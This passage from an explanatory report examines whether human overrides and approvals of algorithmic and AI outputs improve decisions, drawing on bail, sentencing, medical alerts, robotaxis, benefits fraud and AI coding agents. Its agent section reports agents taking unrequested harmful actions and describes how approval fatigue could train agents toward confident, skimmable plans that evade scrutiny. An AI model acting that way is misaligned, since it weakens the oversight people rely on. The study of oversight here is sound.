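The two groups seem to have differed in how they used facts that the score left out. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict judges' decisions from only the information available to the algorithm. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so they were using helpful information when they departed from its predictions. The weaker judges' departures mostly added noise, since these judges did worse than the model. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe earlier research by Kleinberg and colleagues in which a model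 trained to imitate judges also made better decisions than the judges did.

The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct, and too little to warning signs noted by court staff, such as a threat to a victim. They also set money bail more often, whereas the better judges more often required treatment or counselling. After police arrested a different defendant for serious violence during pretrial release, the weaker judges detained more low-risk people, with no detectable change in misconduct rates. When Angelova and colleagues surveyed the judges, the weaker ones attached more importance to demographic factors such as race, and the better ones to mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances. This evidence is observational and therefore only suggestive, but it comes from both court records and the judges' own answers.

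Judges' skill was also fairly stable over time. Their results in the first half of their cases correlated at 0.64 with their results in the second half, after correction for statistical noise. But the estimates were generally too imprecise to assess individual judges reliably. The average judge decided about 610 cases and overrode the algorithm in about 110. A Polish counsellor who changed 0.58% of profiles would need about 19,000 decisions to make as many overrides. Most employers therefore have little chance of identifying their best reviewers from ordinary records alone.

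### What happens when judges override less

Researchers can use elections to compare the same judges at different override rates. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct rates changed little, so fewer overrides did not make the decisions noticeably better or worse.

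In the RAND study *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) examined how often judges followed recommendations to release defendants. About 15% of judges followed them less than 40% of the time, and 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. The second group released over three times as many defendants as the first, yet the defendants assigned to each group had the same recidivism rate. Much of the first group's extra detention therefore seems not to have improved public safety. Racial disparities in detention were also smaller where judges followed the recommendations more often.

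The strict judges' overrides could have done harm even though reoffending did not rise, because each one could keep someone in jail who would have caused no trouble. An agency that measures only crime would miss this harm, and one that measures only the override rate would see judges actively using their discretion.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia's courts began using a risk score statewide in 2002 to keep low-risk people out of jail and prison. It covers people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences who would otherwise face a jail or prison term. If someone scores below a cut-off, the judge's form recommends an alternative punishment, such as probation. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the score changed sentences but did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration.

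An earlier version by Stevenson and Doleac (2019) reports that judges followed only 44% of recommendations for an alternative punishment. The score still affected sentences, since defendants just below the cut-off were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it. To estimate the overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible and ineligible offenders before and after courts adopted the score. Judges jailed fewer low-scoring people but more high-scoring ones, so total incarceration did not fall. New felony convictions within three years rose by about one percentage point in the main estimate, but most alternative tests showed no clear change.

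Judges also used the score less over time. In the early years, 45% to 50% of low-risk defendants received an alternative punishment, but the share later fell to between 35% and 40%. The difference in sentences around the cut-off was largest in the first two years and mostly faded afterwards. Garrett and Monahan's *Judging Risk*, which puts the share at 42% in 2016, found extremely wide variation between judges. Perhaps the novelty wore off, or judges tried the score and did not find it useful. In either case, the rise in overriding does not show that judges had become better at spotting the tool's errors.

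Stevenson and Doleac also looked separately at the half of judges whose sentences responded most to the score, and found no detectable reduction in reoffending there either. If overrides alone had kept the tool from working, these judges should have had better results.

Many of the overrides had little to do with predicting crime. Being under 30 added 13 points to a defendant's risk score, compared with nine points for five or more previous terms behind bars. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. The *Online Appendix* by Stevenson and Doleac (2023) shows that defendants under 23 received sentences about 23% shorter than older defendants with the same score and the same recommended sentence under the state's guidelines. A simulation in the 2019 version suggests that following the tool completely would have raised young people's chance of incarceration by 15 percentage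 points relative to older defendants. Counting each lenient sentence for a high-risk 20-year-old as a prediction error assumes that the judge's only aim was to prevent crime.

The same discretion also allowed less defensible differences. Black defendants received sentences about 12% longer than comparable defendants with the same score and recommended sentence. This gap remained when Stevenson and Doleac controlled for a second risk score that used race as a predictor, so higher predicted risk does not explain it. They found no clear statewide change in racial disparities after courts adopted the tool, but among the judges who responded most to it, Black defendants' sentences rose by about 17% relative to those of white defendants.

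Albright (2023) found that recommendations for lenient bail widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores, because decision-makers differed in how closely they followed the recommendations. If judges in mostly white areas follow lenient recommendations more often, a tool that treats both groups alike can still widen the gap. This seems to conflict with RAND's finding that disparities shrink as judges follow recommendations more, but the effect depends on the tool and on which defendants benefit from it.

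A simpler comparison from Virginia shows that raw override records can be misleading. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* reports that about 14% of offenders reoffended when judges followed the tool's advice to use an alternative punishment, compared with about 26% when judges jailed them instead. The overrides may have caused crime, or judges may have correctly picked out the riskier people and jailed them. Stevenson and Doleac's results make the first explanation less likely. Defendants just above the cut-off, who were more likely to be jailed, were eight percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years, and six points less likely within seven. If the second explanation is right, the judges knew something about risk that the score missed, and the raw figures make their good overrides look like mistakes.

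### Parole supervision in Georgia

An override can also improve outcomes without being a better prediction. Assamidanov and Powell (*Striking a Balance*, 2023) studied parole officers in Georgia, where a score from 1 to 10 sets the recommended level of supervision for someone released from prison. Powell works for the state agency that runs parole supervision. Among 8,352 people whose scores were close to a cut-off, officers chose stricter supervision than recommended for 15% and more lenient supervision for 11%.

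| Officer's decision | People | Arrested again within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the recommendation | 6,157 | 62% |
| Chose stricter supervision | 1,254 | 55% |
| Chose more lenient supervision | 941 | 63% |

These groups differed to begin with. For example, people moved to stricter supervision had more previous convictions for violence but fewer arrests for drug offences. Assamidanov and Powell therefore relied on the random assignment of parolees to officers, some of whom override more readily than others. They concluded that overrides towards stricter supervision reduced reoffending, while overrides towards leniency had no significant effect.

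The first finding suggests that overriding helped, but not necessarily that the officers judged well. Closer supervision might reduce reoffending for almost anyone, in which case choosing people at random would have worked about as well. To show that the officers chose well, a study would have to find that supervision reduced reoffending more among the people they picked than it would have among similar people they left alone. The lenient overrides may be just as valuable, since they freed staff time for people who need it more, with no detectable increase in arrests.

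### Stock decisions and sales forecasts

Shops can measure the results of an override more easily than courts can. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts, where merchants could override software that decided which products to stock. The overrides reduced profitability by almost 6% overall. They reduced it for mature and declining products but increased it for products whose sales were still growing, probably because growing products have little sales history for the software to use, which makes a merchant's knowledge of the market more useful.

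Adjustments to sales forecasts are easier still to evaluate, because the company can later compare both the original and adjusted forecasts with actual sales. Comparing two forecasts of the same sales avoids the problem of difficult cases. In *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) did this with more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. Adjustments improved accuracy on average at three of them. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often made forecasts worse. Planners also did better when they lowered a forecast than when they raised it. Their upward changes were more often in the wrong direction, which suggests optimism.

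The size of a change probably indicates why the planner made it. Suppose software forecasts sales of 1,000 units without accounting for a promotion. A planner who raises the forecast to 1,400 probably has a definite reason. One who changes it to 1,020 may only be reacting to random ups and downs in recent sales, or trying to show that somebody has checked the number. An override rate counts both changes equally, so a company could double its rate by encouraging the kind of small change that tends to do harm.

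### Call screeners and faulty scores

The clearest example of useful overriding comes from a software fault. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who use a risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time the system miscalculated some of the scores, and the researchers could later work out the correct ones.

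The screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They did not know the correct score, so they must have used other information, such as the details of the call or the family's records. The fault was unplanned, but it tested the screeners much as seeded errors would have.

This is good evidence that the screeners did not simply follow the score. It is weaker evidence of how well they protected children, because the researchers judged the displayed score against the score the system should have produced, which can also be wrong. Large calculation errors may also be easier to notice than a correctly calculated score that misleads in a particular case. A reviewer who can catch calculation errors may do no better than the bail judges at recognizing misleading scores.

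### How much people override, and what they know

The number of overrides turns out to be a poor guide to their value. More exceptions went with worse hires, but the better and weaker bail judges overrode at similar rates, and forecasters improved accuracy at most of the companies studied. Within several settings, some overrides helped while others did not:

| Setting | All overrides together | Helped | Did not help |
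|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | More misconduct at the same release rate | Those of about 10% of judges | Those of about 90% of judges |
| Parole supervision | No combined estimate | Moves to stricter supervision | Moves to more lenient supervision, with no clear effect on arrests |
| Car parts | Lower profit | Growing products | Mature and declining products |
| Sales forecasts | More accurate at three of four companies | Large changes, and reductions more than increases | Many small changes |

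The overrider's private information explains more of this pattern than the override rate does. Merchants and forecasters did best where they probably knew something the software did not, and the call screeners could compare the score with what they had heard. But extra information is not enough. All the bail judges received the same kind of report on each defendant, and most used it in ways that made their decisions worse. The better judges seem to have used only the few extra facts that mattered.

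An organisation can use this without ranking its staff. It could record which fact outside the system led to each override, then check which of those facts went with correct overrides across the whole office. The city's judges together made about 6,800 overrides, enough to compare common reasons such as an out-of-state address and a threat to a victim. The office could then tell reviewers which facts to look for, or add the useful ones to the software. A court would still lack outcomes for detained defendants, so a fair comparison would need near-random assignment of cases, as in Angelova and colleagues' study.

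### Older scores and newer AI

Most of the court evidence concerns simple tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that courts mostly use traditional statistical scores, often a sum of points for age and criminal record. They found only one modern machine-learning system in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board. They explain that machine learning helps most with images, sound and text, while a criminal record contains only a few relevant variables.

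The findings probably still apply to decisions based on such short lists of facts. In Virginia, the official score had an AUC of 0.579, and a more complex model that Stevenson and Doleac built with extra data reached only 0.591. Both are weak predictors, and newer AI using the same records would probably not be much better. Weak tools make many errors that reviewers could correct, so it is discouraging that so few of the bail judges improved on such a tool.

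The findings are harder to apply to AI that can read a whole case file. Such a system would see much of the information that gave the better judges an advantage, such as notes about mental health or a threat. Reviewers would keep an advantage only on things that nobody had written down. But a language model can invent a previous conviction, which a points system with correct inputs cannot do. To correct that error, a reviewer has to open the file rather than predict behaviour, so the call screeners may be a better guide to such cases than the bail judges.

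Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also take the frequent overrides and falling use of scores as reassurance that risk tools have not caused automation bias among judges. That inference is reasonable for these tools, which give a busy, independent official a number with little argument behind it. But the same record is weak evidence about AI that explains its recommendation and answers objections, like the agent that swayed most of the analysts' choices in Anthropic's trial.

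## Deployment logs and failures: hospital alerts, vehicles, benefits and AI agents

Hospitals, vehicle companies and software firms log many human interventions, usually without a control group or anything like the near-random assignment of bail cases. These logs become much more informative when someone later checks which of the system's outputs were right, as hospital researchers have done many times.

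### Medication alerts

When a doctor orders a drug, the prescribing software may warn about an allergy, a high dose, poor kidney function or an interaction with another drug. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which average override rates ranged from 46% to 96%, compared with 0.58% for the Polish counsellors. The usual worry is that doctors have stopped reading the alerts, and few people take the high rates as a sign that doctors supervise the software well.

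In many of these studies, pharmacists or physicians read patients' charts and judged whether a sample of overrides had been appropriate. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, which covers warnings about drugs that are risky for people with weak kidneys, reviewers judged only 85 of the 289 overrides they checked to be appropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, on drug interactions in primary care, reports a much higher share of appropriate overrides. The last three rows of the table come from an intensive care study that Poly and colleagues included.

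| Type of alert | Alerts that doctors overrode | Checked overrides that experts found appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interactions, primary care | 60% | 68% |
| Kidney function, outpatients | 78% | 29% |
| Kidney function, intensive care | 97% | 88% |
| Dose, intensive care | 97% | 44% |
| Drugs unsuitable for older people, intensive care | 2% | 14% |

The override rate is a poor measure of how good the overrides were. Intensive care doctors dismissed nearly all the kidney alerts and were mostly right, partly because many of the alerts concerned routine doses of minerals such as potassium. They rarely dismissed the alerts about older patients, but were usually wrong when they did. Some of the samples are small, and the last row is based on only 21 overrides.

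The experts' judgements seem to track harm to patients. In the intensive care study, possible or definite harm from the drug followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. Nearly all of these harms were possible rather than definite. Sicker patients might also have had more inappropriate overrides, which could explain some of the gap, although adjusting for age and organ failure made almost no difference.

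In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) judged the alerts as well as the doctors' responses. They found that only 28 of the 382 alerts they examined from an emergency department in Seoul suited the patient's condition.

| | Doctor overrode the alert | Doctor followed it | Response unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert was right (28) | 15 | 13 | 0 |
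| Alert was wrong (354) | 340 | 8 | 6 |

These doctors' catch rate and override precision, both 96%, look excellent compared with obeying every alert, but no hospital would do that with a system that was wrong 93% of the time. A more realistic comparison is with having no alerts. If the doctors had then kept every order as written, they would have been wrong in the 28 cases where the alert was right. With the alerts, they were wrong in 23 cases and perhaps in the six unclear ones too. On balance, the alerts therefore prevented at most five mistakes, and may have caused one more than they prevented.

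The doctors also overrode 15 of the 28 alerts that were right, a false override rate of 54%. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes alert fatigue, in which false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians miss the warnings that matter. There were about 13 wrong alerts for every right one, so dismissing such alerts by default can be reasonable if ignoring a right alert does less than about 13 times as much harm as obeying a wrong one. Removing some of the 354 wrong alerts would probably achieve more than telling doctors to pay more attention.

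Park and colleagues also found that the log undercounted overrides. It classed 182 of the 382 alerts as accepted, but at least 155 of those were overrides. Doctors often deleted an order after an alert and then entered the same order again within 48 hours. The chart review put the override rate at 92.9%, compared with 61.9% in their earlier study of the same department, which used log data alone. The two rates aren't fully comparable, because the hospital had changed its alert database and the researchers chose alerts that doctors often overrode. The reviewers agreed only moderately about which alerts were relevant, and less about how the doctors had responded.

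Hospitals can change the engagement rate without changing anyone's judgement. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they concerned, warnings stopped 54% and reminders stopped 1%. Across all three levels, the system stopped 33%. If the hospital turned every reminder into a warning and doctors heeded the new warnings at the same 54% rate, the total would rise to 55%. The levels cover different problems, so doctors might well ignore more of the new warnings. Even so, the rate is a poor measure of how carefully people think because it depends so much on how hard a screen is to dismiss.

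### Miles per disengagement

Companies that test self-driving cars usually put a safety driver behind the wheel. For years, California made them report each disengagement, meaning each time the driver took control because of a technical failure or other concern. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), test vehicles covered more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025. Outsiders often treat a company's miles per disengagement as a safety score. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog, for example, pointed out that the figure for Nuro, which is preparing a robotaxi service with Uber, fell from 2,044 in 2024 to 646 in 2025.

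Either worse software or a move to harder roads could explain why Nuro's drivers took over more often. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 miles in a city centre and once every 10,000 miles in a quiet suburb, and the driver always steps in. A company that drives 10% of its 100,000 miles in the city will report 19 disengagements, or one every 5,300 miles. If it drives half of them there with the same software, it will report 55, or one every 1,800 miles.

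Differences between drivers also distort the figure. Suppose the car makes ten dangerous mistakes over another 100,000 miles. A cautious driver takes over all ten times, and 30 more times when the car would have coped, which gives 2,500 miles per disengagement. A relaxed driver takes over for six of the mistakes and four times when there was no danger, which gives 10,000. The relaxed driver's company looks four times as good, although its driver failed to act on four dangerous mistakes. If investors and journalists compare companies this way, managers have an incentive to tell drivers to take over less readily, which would be especially harmful because other road users bear the risk during the test.

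California is now replacing the measure. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that companies and others wanted to avoid reporting large numbers of routine deactivations unrelated to safety. In its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, the department supports collecting cases in which a test driver took over because a system failure had impaired the car's ability to drive. This change should remove many harmless takeovers from the count, but it does not add cases in which a driver should have acted and did not. Somebody also still has to decide which failures were relevant.

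Collisions reveal some of those missed moments. The new rules California approved in April 2026 expand collision reporting and require data on miles travelled, according to the state DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) adds that companies must report immobilised vehicles, and that since July police officers can issue a notice when they see an apparent traffic violation. The company then has 72 hours to respond.

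Crash records measure harm more directly than takeovers do, but fatal crashes are too rare to reveal much about a test fleet's safety. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven. Nine million test miles without a death would show, with 95% confidence, only that the fleet's death rate was below about 33 per 100 million miles. Minor crashes are common enough to compare sooner, provided the comparison accounts for road type.

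Crash records from cars with a safety driver measure the software and the driver together, while records from cars without one come much closer to measuring the software alone, a baseline missing from most studies of human review. The California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) separates about 3.9 million miles with a safety driver from 0.55 million without one in the year to November 2024. Comparing crash rates between the two would probably make the software look safer than it is, because a sensible company removes the driver first where the car already does well.

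The state can't count safety-driver takeovers in cars that have no driver, so it has to rely on other evidence to find problems. In November 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo's robotaxis from state freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The cars had driven through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

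Driverless cars get help from remote staff, but disclosures about this have been hard to interpret. In 2023 the New York Times reported that workers at the robotaxi company Cruise assisted its cars every 2.5 to 5 miles. Its chief executive replied that cars received remote help only 2% to 4% of the time, and that many sessions began before the car had determined that it needed help. The two figures could both be right if, for example, the cars averaged 20 miles an hour and a typical session lasted 10 to 35 seconds. Neither figure shows how often remote staff prevented a crash or gave a bad instruction.

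A new California law addresses one such problem more usefully. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports that it requires stronger operator support from 2028 and allows fines of up to $10,000 when a vehicle obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes. Because the fine depends on how long the obstruction lasts, a company can't avoid it by showing that a remote operator answered promptly.

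### Fraud findings and insurance claims

The Polish records do not show how many profiles were wrong, but Michigan later reviewed its fraud findings. Between 2013 and 2015, the state's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to identify people suspected of claiming benefits fraudulently, and often issued the finding with no human involvement. The agency concluded that 85% of the 40,195 fully automated findings were wrong, as were 44% of another 22,589 in which staff had played some part.

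The error rate was about half as high when staff were involved, but staff may have caught most of the false accusations or none of them. The figures cover only findings of fraud, so they leave out anyone whom staff cleared. Suppose both groups began with 85 false accusations in every 100, and staff never cleared a guilty person. To bring the share of false findings down to 44%, staff would have had to clear about 73 of the 85 innocent people, a catch rate of 86%. But the groups probably differed from the start, since the software could find fraud automatically when a claimant did not answer a questionnaire in time. If staff simply received the clearer cases, 44% of their findings could have been false even if they caught no false accusations.

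Whichever explanation is right, a 44% error rate is terrible for the people concerned. About 9,900 people or claims received a false finding of fraud after some human involvement. An agency that reported only the share of cases with human involvement would have counted all of them as successes. Michigan stopped issuing fully automated findings in 2015 and agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

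Review time is sometimes more informative than the number of reviews. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said its software did not use AI and only matched codes for routine, low-cost procedures. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care.

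Cigna's reply is relevant to how much harm the practice did, since a simple matching rule might have been right most of the time. But 1.2 seconds is still too short to read a medical file. A very short review time is therefore good evidence that human involvement was nominal, although a long one is weak evidence of care. Review times don't show how many of the rejections were wrong, so someone would have to read a sample of the claims to find out.

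### Approving and interrupting AI agents

AI agents generate a new kind of log, because they can ask for permission many times in one task. Claude Code, the agent from Anthropic's trial with analysts, originally asked users by default to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the whole plans that the agent presents.

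Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people approve without reading. The rate alone doesn't show this, because most commands are harmless and a careful user might approve just as many. The gap between commands and plans doesn't show it either, because a plan can be safe and still not be what the user wanted. The rate also leaves out many risky decisions because the agent never asks for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or told the agent to stop asking about a type of command.

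Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. Testers refused only six commands that the check would have allowed, so requiring their approval as well would have raised the share caught to 89.6%.

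In August 2026 Anthropic began making the automated check the default in place of manual approval, although it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The experiment supports that decision fairly well, but Anthropic published it to explain a change to its own product, and the testers had no project of their own to protect. Anthropic also doesn't report false override rates, meaning how often the testers or the check blocked safe commands.

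Its comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Among sessions that a safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own mode, and those who keep manual approval on may be doing riskier work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

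### What experienced users do differently

An earlier analysis, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), examines how users' supervision of an agent changes with experience. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for newer users.

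Counting approvals would therefore suggest that people supervise less as they gain experience, while counting interruptions would suggest that they supervise more. Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop checking every step and instead watch for trouble. The Decoder, a technology news site, stresses that they give agents more freedom but don't intervene much more often. The rise of four percentage points in interruptions fits either description. Some of that rise may not come from learning, because people who reach 750 sessions probably differ from those who gave up after ten.

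An interruption rate also includes interruptions made for any reason, and most were unrelated to catching a dangerous mistake. About 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users interrupted because they had enough help already or wanted to do the next step themselves.

Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic presents both this fall and the rise in interruptions among experienced customers as good signs. Both readings are plausible, since a better agent needs less correction and a skilled user may spot more to correct. But the rate can't serve as a safety target if a rise and a fall both count as good signs.

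Humans were also less involved in harder work. Agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models had some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on complex tasks. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them. In Claude Code, the agent partly compensated by stopping to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This form of oversight depends on the agent recognizing when it is unsure, and Anthropic acknowledges that it may not be stopping at the right moments. Anthropic also relied on a model to classify the actions and could not see any later review in its customers' own systems.

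### Code review after output doubled

People can also supervise an agent by checking its finished work. Software companies usually ask a second developer to review a pull request, a proposed change to the code, before it goes into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose technology chief told developers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests up to April 2026.

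Output per developer doubled after ten months. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Because the total grew, the number reviewed by a person still grew about 2.4 times, and the number with a written human comment grew about 1.7 times. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

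| Human review | Share before | Share after | Number before | Number after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any review | 89% | 68% | 89 | 211 |
| Review with a written comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| No review | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |

The numbers are per 100 pull requests at the earlier volume. The company could truthfully report either that its staff reviewed more than twice as many changes as before or that the number of unreviewed changes had grown ninefold. Most of the additional reviews were approvals without a comment. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while silent approvals roughly doubled.

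Quality did not visibly fall as a result. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. If human review had been preventing many serious errors and nothing had replaced it, these figures would probably have worsened. The automated reviewers may have caught the errors instead, or the lost human reviews may have been of little use.

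However, He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain. Developers also have to notice a fault before they undo a change, and they may notice fewer faults when fewer of them read the code. The evidence suggests that quality has not suddenly collapsed, but it doesn't show whether the loss of review is harmless or is letting problems slowly build up.

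Review time is as hard to interpret here as it was in the job centre. After the announcement, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance than comparable changes by the same author, and received about 9% more comments. The extra time could reflect more careful review or just waiting, because the measure includes time when the reviewer is busy with something else.

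A project-wide review rate of 75% could include a few people whose work hardly anyone else reads. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects, where people reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written changes was typically 8 percentage points lower, but the gap vanished when each contributor counted equally, so a small number of prolific contributors seem to account for it. For people who run fleets of agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

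The reviews that do take place can be quite intensive. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Zhong and colleagues, who analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code than on human-written code. It also cites Duma and colleagues, who found that many AI-written changes get no review, and that people involved in the others are often steering the agent instead of checking its code independently. A simple count of pull request comments may therefore record instructions to the agent as scrutiny.

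### Whether supervising agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that these problems are self-reinforcing. A user must pursue their own goal, follow a long stream of plans and actions, and judge each request for approval, often faster than anyone can read. Users get tired and approve by habit. Over time they also lose skill, as Bainbridge argued of plant operators, and those who learn a task with an agent may never acquire it.

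They also describe how bad approvals could make the agent itself worse. Developers may train agents on user feedback, or judge them by how often users approve. If a tired person approves whatever sounds confident, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. These make the next person less likely to look closely, and the cycle repeats. This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever approval is treated as evidence that somebody has properly checked an action and found it correct.

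The evidence is better for the first part of the argument than for the rest. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, which is consistent with approval fatigue. But a decline within one session is not a loss of skill, and experienced users interrupt more often, which fits poorly with the idea that practice simply makes people passive. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on skill loss from other kinds of automation and early studies of AI use, but they ran no experiment. They present the training loop as a possibility, and nobody has yet measured it in a deployed agent.

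Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a longer plan is still running. They also doubt that people will have time to adapt before agents change again. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but point out that a tired person may not read them.

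Their remedies include having people record their own view first, grouping related actions into one review, scheduling breaks and having staff regularly do the task without AI. Organisations could also check the logs for warning signs, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or disagreement that declines over time. Both signs are ambiguous, because a better agent would produce them too. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that such measures amount to workplace surveillance and lose their value once they become targets. A reviewer who knows that managers are tracking time and disagreement can wait a little longer before clicking and reject a harmless action now and then. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting errors in the agent's output to test whether people are still paying attention.

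## Tests with known answers: measuring whether reviewers catch errors

Airports already plant errors much as Mitchell and colleagues suggest for AI agents. Security screeners search X-ray images of passengers' bags for bombs, guns and knives. Real threats are too rare for ordinary logs to show who would spot one, so many airports use threat image projection (TIP), which adds a stored X-ray image of a threat to the image of a real passenger's bag. The idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales quote the psychologist Broadbent, who noted in 1964 that people had often suggested mixing artificial signals with real ones to help radar monitors and factory inspectors.

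### How threat image projection works

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, studied a European airport where software was set to add a fictional threat to the X-ray images of 2.9% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the image again without it; otherwise, staff inspect the bag. The screener's score is their catch rate, the share of fictional threats they spot. EU rules require extra training for anyone whose score falls below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise staff for their scores.

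The airport's records covered 728 screeners and about 1.2 million fictional threats over four years. Some threats are much harder to see than others, so a screener can get a low score through bad luck. Buser and colleagues therefore measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners.

| Reliability | Suitable for | Fictional threats needed per screener in six months, on average |
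|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | A first impression, or comparing groups | 125 |
| 0.8 | Decisions about individuals, such as compulsory retraining | 214 |
| 0.9 | The same decisions, ideally | 481 |

The average screener saw 345 test images in six months. By the end of the study, most screeners scored close to the maximum, so the differences between them were small and a reliability of 0.9 would have taken 728 images, more than anyone saw. The screeners may have become better at the job or learned to recognise the images. Each of the airport's two image libraries showed about 250 objects from four angles, and the airport replaced as little as 10% of the images a year. Few other employers could plant even 214 errors per reviewer in six months, so most should use such tests to assess a whole office rather than rank its staff.

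### Whether the scores carry over to real threats

Real attacks are too rare to check the scores against, but airports also run covert tests, in which testers try to carry prohibited items through security. In 1,184 of these tests, screeners found the item 79% of the time. Screeners with a TIP score one standard deviation higher had almost 1.5 times the odds of finding the item, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. Screeners found a smaller share of the covert test items than of the fictional threats. The scores therefore help identify better screeners, but an airport where screeners spot 90% of fictional threats should expect them to miss more than 10% of real ones.

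Unrealistic images explain some of the difference. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 TIP images, and about a third of the images looked unrealistic. A bomb might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse. But only one flaw, poor alignment with other items, made threats easier to spot in a follow-up experiment with 83 screeners. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) estimated that removing it would raise the miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. The rest of the difference may be because the covert tests were harder.

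Reading X-rays is also only one part of airport security. In 2015, undercover testers got weapons or explosive materials past US airport security 95% of the time, according to Good Morning America. Those tests covered the whole checkpoint, so this could have happened even if screeners had scored well on X-ray images.

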